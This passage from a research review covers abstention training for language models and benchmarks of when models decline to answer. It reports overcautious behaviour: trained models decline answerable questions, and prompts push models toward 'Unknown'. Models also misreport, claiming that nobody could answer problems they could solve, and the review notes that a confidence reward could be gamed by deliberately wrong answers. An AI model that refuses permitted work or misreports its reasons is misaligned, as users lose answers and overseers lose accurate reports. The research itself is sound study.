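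Each penalty requires training a separate model. When Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

### Comparing models that answer different numbers of questions

These results don't show whether a model has learned to abstain well, because a model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second gives more correct answers and might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

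Methods can be compared fairly at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 73% of questions, the comparison ranks an untrained model's answers by a confidence score and keeps the top 73%. Both systems then answer equally often, so the one with the lower error rate is better.

At a fixed coverage, there are only two ways to lower the risk. The model can give better answers, or it can choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call these answering ability and distinguishing ability, and separate them exactly:

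r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r is the risk, c is the coverage and r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions the final system answers. G_dis is the share of the withheld questions that the original model answered wrongly.

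For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. Training corrects a net 5 of these. The trained model withholds 30 answers, 24 of them to questions the original model got wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 15.7%. In the formula, r₀/c is 0.4/0.7 = 0.571, G_ans is 5/70 = 0.071, and G_dis is 24/30 = 0.8, so r = 0.571 − 0.071 − 0.343 = 0.157.

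Without the five corrections, the risk would be 16/70 = 22.9%. If the system had withheld 30 answers at random, about 12 would have been wrong, and the risk without corrections would have stayed at 40%. Most of the improvement in this example comes from choosing the right answers to withhold.

### What abstention training improves

Zhang and colleagues used this split to compare TruthRL with filters on the original model. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The table gives the averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

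| System | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Filter using the probability of the answer's words | 0 | 59.5% |
| Filter that asks the model whether its answer is true | 0 | 74.8% |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 0 | 84.6% |

A filter can't change the answers, so its answering ability is zero by definition. Compared with the weakest filter, TruthRL seems to have taught the model a great deal about when to abstain, but that advantage disappears when the filter uses semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's answers were still better in all nine combinations.

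This is less surprising given that TruthRL also rewards correct answers, which trains the model to answer well. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because semantic entropy required ten extra answers to each question, while a model trained with TruthRL decides whether to abstain as it writes its answer. But a probe on the model's hidden state at the end of its answer needs no extra answers either, and at TruthRL's coverage its risk was almost the same as semantic entropy's (31.5% for the probe and 31.3% for semantic entropy).

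The split also uses the original model's answers to measure how well the trained model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. If the model learned the answer to a question it used to get wrong during training but still abstained, that counts as a good abstention.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If better answers are the main benefit, a developer could train only for accuracy and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS:

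1. Train the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so that it never benefits from abstaining.
2. Fit a confidence score to the trained model's answers, and withhold those below a threshold.

They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table shows the average risk in percent when each filtered system answered as many questions as the method on its left. Both filters use a probe, and the numbers after TruthRL are the rewards for abstaining.

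| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with a filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to the original model without further training. TruthRL did better than that filter but slightly worse than TAPS, which had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average.

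That small lead over TruthRL comes entirely from one model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, TAPS lowered the risk by 5.05 points. On the other two models, its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. TAPS therefore appears to roughly equal the best abstention training on ordinary models and may beat it on reasoning models, though one reasoning model is weak evidence.

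The clearer advantage of TAPS is control over when the model abstains. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds, and either could change its threshold at any time. A filter on top of TruthRL can only make the model answer less often, because TruthRL produces no answer to release when it abstains.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama-3.1-8B it often made the model's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, much worse. A probe refitted after training separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before. A company that retrains its model should therefore also refit its probe.

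Zhang and colleagues used one language model as the judge in training and another in testing, so that a model couldn't gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes. On 300 outputs that people also checked, the testing judge agreed with them 91% of the time and accepted only one answer it should have rejected.

### The narrow range of answer rates

TruthRL's reward for abstaining should control how often the model answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores a, the model should answer when its probability p of being correct satisfies p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 25% to 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered differed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model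 and dataset. For one model on TriviaQA, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

At a = −1, where abstaining earns no more than an error, the model answered nearly everything. Raising a to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, and raising it further had little additional effect.

GRPO's normalization probably explains this. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread. In a group of four abstentions and one error, if the reward is 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, each abstention gets a score of 0.5 and the error gets −2. If the reward for abstaining is −0.9 instead, the differences are ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the scores are the same. In groups with only abstentions and errors, any abstention reward above −1 therefore has the same effect. On their logic puzzles, Mohamadi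 and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division, and different penalties produced clearly different abstention rates.

### When training silences a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection to penalizing errors. A rational agent can use the threshold rule to decide when to answer, but training changes a model in small steps, which can lead to a model that answers nothing.

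In one simulation, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and a wrong answer loses L = 4.5 points. The threshold for answering is then 82%, so the model should answer the easy half and abstain on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. A model that starts by answering nearly everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Because the decision to answer depends on a mechanism shared by all questions, training the model to avoid the hard questions also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

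The model then has trouble recovering. If P is its probability of answering, each training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. A model that almost never answers is rarely rewarded for a correct answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

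The researchers confirmed the prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 500 questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

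A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering these questions within ten steps. It answered none for roughly 6,000 more steps, then recovered and answered about 65% of them on average. Reinforced Hesitation produced milder versions of both outcomes. With L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

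The experiment by Che and colleagues is close to a worst case, because they chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model made its decision in its first word. TruthRL's penalty of 1 makes it less likely that answering everything loses points, which may be why TruthRL reduced hallucination without making the model stop answering. Training for abstention can also fail less severely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's coverage changed little with the reward, but it was still between 19% and 92%, depending on the model and dataset.

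Che and colleagues propose a fix that closely resembles TAPS. In training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence c. It earns points for being right and loses (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system applies a threshold to c only after training. Without the points for being right, the model could improve its score on hard questions by giving wrong answers on purpose and reporting low confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

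### A change of dataset

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether such gains carry over to new questions. They trained Qwen3-14B to abstain with four versions of reinforcement learning. As an alternative, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. They did all the training on TriviaQA and tested on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine.

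A correct answer scored 1 − t and an error scored −t, where t was the required confidence of 65% or 85%. This is the threshold rule on a different scale, and a model that always abstains scores 0. The table averages the scores at the two thresholds.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
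| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. On NQ-Open, it still beat the filter on average, but the system would have scored better by answering no questions. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers the system released were right. The selector's AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.787, against 0.648 for the model's own confidence, so it had learned something general about which answers are more likely to be right. But the threshold that suited TriviaQA was too lenient for harder questions.

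Strict marking explains part of the shortfall. Terven and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it matched a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. Correcting these marks raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether answering helped.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer much less often, but none of the planned comparisons between its versions gave a clear result, and results varied widely across the three training runs of each version. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for this training, against 10,000 for most of Zhang and colleagues' models, so their result is weak evidence of what larger-scale training would achieve.

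### Three kinds of cost

A model that learns to abstain can lose three different things, and studies often report only one of them.

Every method of training a model to say it does not know makes it answer fewer questions. This does no harm by itself if all the withheld answers would have been wrong.

**Fewer correct answers** are another well-established cost, but the size of the loss varies. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the system withheld six right answers and corrected five wrong ones, so the number of correct answers fell only from 60 to 59. The same calculation with Zhang and colleagues' figures for TruthRL gives results ranging from a loss of 8.6 correct answers per 100 questions to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss was on obscure facts, where Qwen3-8B answered only a fifth of the questions. In the mathematics experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the loss was 1 per 100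 with the mildest penalty and about 26 with the harshest.

Training a model to say it does not know might also make it unable to answer questions it could answer before. None of these experiments shows this happening, and several provide evidence against it. Che and colleagues' silenced model was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked their puzzle model again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, its share of solved puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. TruthRL improved the answers in every combination that Zhang and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues also report that rewriting fine-tuning answers did not degrade their models' capabilities.

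Most of this evidence concerns the kind of question used in training, and it doesn't cover every method. R-Tuning and UCPO had higher risk than a simple filter on the original model at the same coverage. Their models may have chosen poorly which answers to withhold, or they may have become worse at answering. Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes only for TruthRL.

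## What benchmarks show about declining and capability

Benchmarks compare many models on the same questions, whereas experiments on abstention training compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Benchmarks can therefore test whether the models that know the most are also the best at declining when they don't know the answer. So far, models that know more have not reliably been better at declining.

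### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They sorted the unanswerable ones by what is wrong with them:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false, such as that some leopards have wings.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
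- The accompanying information leaves out a necessary fact.
- The question is too vague to show what the user wants.

To get unanswerable mathematics and science problems, they took standard exam problems and deleted everything before the final question.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions defined abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, correcting a false assumption, or giving an approximate answer with a warning that it might be out of date. The judge also saw whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its verdicts.

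The main score is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. Models declined almost all the questions in one set with unknowable answers, but almost none of the medical questions from which the researchers had removed patient details. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary benchmarks.

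### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on unanswerable questions. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets, although the training raised accuracy on answerable problems in those subjects. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often made one up.

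Raising the reasoning limit for one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of problems and fell on another. Doubt appeared more often in the models' written reasoning than in their final answers, so some failures came after signs of the problem had already appeared in the reasoning.

Results from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, suggest a possible cause. The early stages, which used example answers and human preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess.

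A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The models could therefore recognise more unanswerable questions than they normally declined to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how current models behave.

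### Questions about things added later

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 more recent models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but none of the largest commercial ones. Its questions are about the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items and creatures.

The models could search a copy of the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions draw on those pages. The 300 unanswerable ones draw on pages created after that date, so the answer should be in neither the searchable copy nor the model's memory. Each question begins with a short scene about familiar parts of the game, which leads the search towards related but insufficient passages.

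One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The game added this item after the cut-off, and the right answer is 4. The models responded in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B answered that the passages listed only other kinds of horse armor and that it would need to know whether a copper one existed. This is a correct abstention.
- Qwen3 32B answered that the item was not part of the game and would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial.
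- Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages to read, invented a value of 8.

Another language model sorted the responses into these three groups. It matched the majority of three human readers on 96% of 70 sampled responses.

A model can guess the answers to a few of the unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data predates all the new pages, scored 19.8% on the unanswerable questions without searching, probably by assuming that new items follow old rules. DeclineCraft counts such guesses as failures to abstain even when they are right.

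### One search helps and further searches hurt

Thirteen of the models can answer with or without written reasoning, which makes 40 configurations. Thakur and colleagues tested each configuration without a search, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two more searches if the model judged the passages insufficient. The table gives the averages.

| | No search | One search | Up to three rounds |
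|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it in none. Models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they were not simply declining more often. A passage that lists every kind of horse armor except copper probably makes the gap easier to notice. The prompt wording may also have helped. Models were told to decline by writing that they did not know the answer or, after a search, that the context did not contain it, which they may do more readily.

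Further searching lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and barely changed accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. It declined to answer after one search, but after more searching it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and described the wrong one.

The amount of text seems to cause part of the decline in correct abstention. In the same 11 models, Thakur and colleagues found that correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages from a single search to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% with repeated searching. When they improved the search by rewriting the queries and re-sorting the results by relevance, average accuracy rose slightly but abstention fell in all 12 models tested, although the change was rarely significant for an individual model.

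### Larger and newer models

After one search, accuracy rose with total parameters across 20 open-weight models (rank correlation 0.60). Correct abstention was not significantly correlated with size (−0.24) or release date. Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest effect on abstention in either direction, but an effect as strong as the one on accuracy is unlikely.

A model's family seems to matter more than its accuracy in how often it admits not knowing. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B had almost the same accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.2%. Gemini admitted not knowing on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen did so on 36.0%, or 15.6% when it reasoned first. Gemma 3 4B was much less accurate, at 53.5%, but admitted not knowing on 56.7%.

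### Thinking and premise denial

Without a search, turning on written reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models that offer the choice, and raised it in none. The average fall was 14 percentage points. Because the weights were the same in both conditions, this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two differently trained models would. After one search, turning on reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by an average of 11.6 points in the other seven.

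When models reasoned without searching, just over half of the abstentions they lost became premise denials. Across the 13 models, 372 answers changed from admitting ignorance to denying that the thing asked about existed, and only 51 changed the other way. The result depends on whether a premise denial counts as declining. When Thakur and colleagues counted it, reasoning without a search no longer lowered the average rate but raised it by 1.9 points, with significant increases in five models and decreases in three. Newer models also did significantly better than older ones under this rule, because they deny premises more often. The effects of searching did not change direction.

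AbstentionBench counts correcting a false assumption as abstaining, so its judge would probably have accepted many of the responses that DeclineCraft marks as failures. Both benchmarks report that reasoning reduces abstention, but because they define abstention differently, their results support each other less than they would if the definitions matched.

Thakur and colleagues exclude premise denials because an item may exist even if a model's sources don't mention it. This reason is convincing when the model goes on to give a value of 0, which is a wrong answer. It is less convincing when the model only writes that it knows of no such item in the game, because a player who has just seen one will understand that the model is out of date, though a program acting on the answer may not detect this. The prompt also didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues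 have not tested whether saying so would reduce the denials.

### Lost answers and lost skill

The Trust-Align training method teaches models to answer only from retrieved documents and to decline otherwise. Thakur and colleagues used one search to compare two Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from.

| Model | Admitted not knowing | Attempted answerable questions | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when it attempted |
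|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

The models declined many questions that their original versions had answered correctly, and their overall accuracy fell by more than half. They seem to have kept their skill, since their accuracy on the questions they attempted stayed close to the original.

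The last column, however, makes Trust-Align look slightly better than it should, because the models in each pair attempted different questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.2% on the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, so it must have scored about 57% on the other 305, compared with 52.2% for Trust-Align. The same calculation for the larger pair gives about 65% for the original model and 57.4% for Trust-Align.

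On these figures, withheld answers account for about 24 of the 26.4 points of accuracy that the smaller model lost, and worse answers for about 2. For the larger model, withheld answers account for about 30 points and worse answers for about 3. Roughly nine tenths of the loss therefore came from withheld answers, and the rest may be a small loss of skill. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, models trained with TruthRL showed no such loss of skill, and their answers improved.

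DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align's training discourages. This explains only a small part of the refusals, because the search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions and the Trust-Align models still declined more than half of them.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining without improving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

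### When the prompt causes the declining

A third model, Abstain-R1, declined to answer 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was trained from. Most of that difference came from Abstain-R1's prompt template. When Thakur and colleagues gave the same template to Qwen2.5-3B without further training, its rate rose to 75.7%, while the share of answerable questions it attempted fell to 75.9%.

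Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this a general objection in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models 1,000 logic problems with conclusions that were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder of the two datasets fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the same option to four-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects made little difference.

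The wording of the third option hardly mattered. The models chose it almost as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When asked why they had declined, the models attributed it to the problem in at least 94.6% of cases, writing that nobody could answer it.

Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% right, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers take this as proof that the models could have answered. But a model would also score 66% if it could solve about a third of the problems and guessed at the rest. The extra option did suppress correct answers, but "Unknown" may have been a fair response to most of the declined problems. At 66% confidence, answering is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less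 than about twice the reward for a right answer.

The models used the third option selectively, choosing "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct answer. In a true-or-false puzzle, a third option also suggests that some conclusions can't be settled, which may be why a meaningless word worked.

In this test, larger chat versions of Gemma 4 chose "Unknown" less often than smaller ones when the problem had an answer. Even so, a high score on any abstention benchmark may partly reflect how strongly the prompt invites a model to decline. DeclineCraft's prompts invite declining on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because they contain a ready-made sentence for it.

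### Right, wrong and declined in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests the strongest commercial models on factual knowledge in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Every question has an answer, so a model that declines to answer always gives up a chance of being right.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. This rate alone is a poor measure of usefulness. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

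When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In October 2026, the three highest net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. By then the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

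The published figures let us calculate how often some of these models were wrong and how often they declined. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Artificial Analysis published the figures for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and those for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 that summer. All values are percentages, and the last two columns are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

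| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Earlier | 61 | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Earlier | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58–59 | 5 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when Artificial Analysis tested it, but it rarely declined to answer and was wrong on more than a third of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon showed about as much knowledge on a somewhat harder set and was wrong on about one question in 20. How much a model knows is therefore a poor guide to how often it will give a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 is a smaller example. It got about two more questions in 100 right than Fable 5 and about two more wrong, and its net score stayed at 43.

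Of the two current leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 gave nine or ten more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Gemini may have missed those nine or ten answers because it declined questions or because it had learned less than Claude, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. A second run in which Gemini had to answer every question could. If its score then rose to Claude's 68%, declining had held back answers it could recall or guess, and if the score stayed near 59%, declining had made almost no difference.
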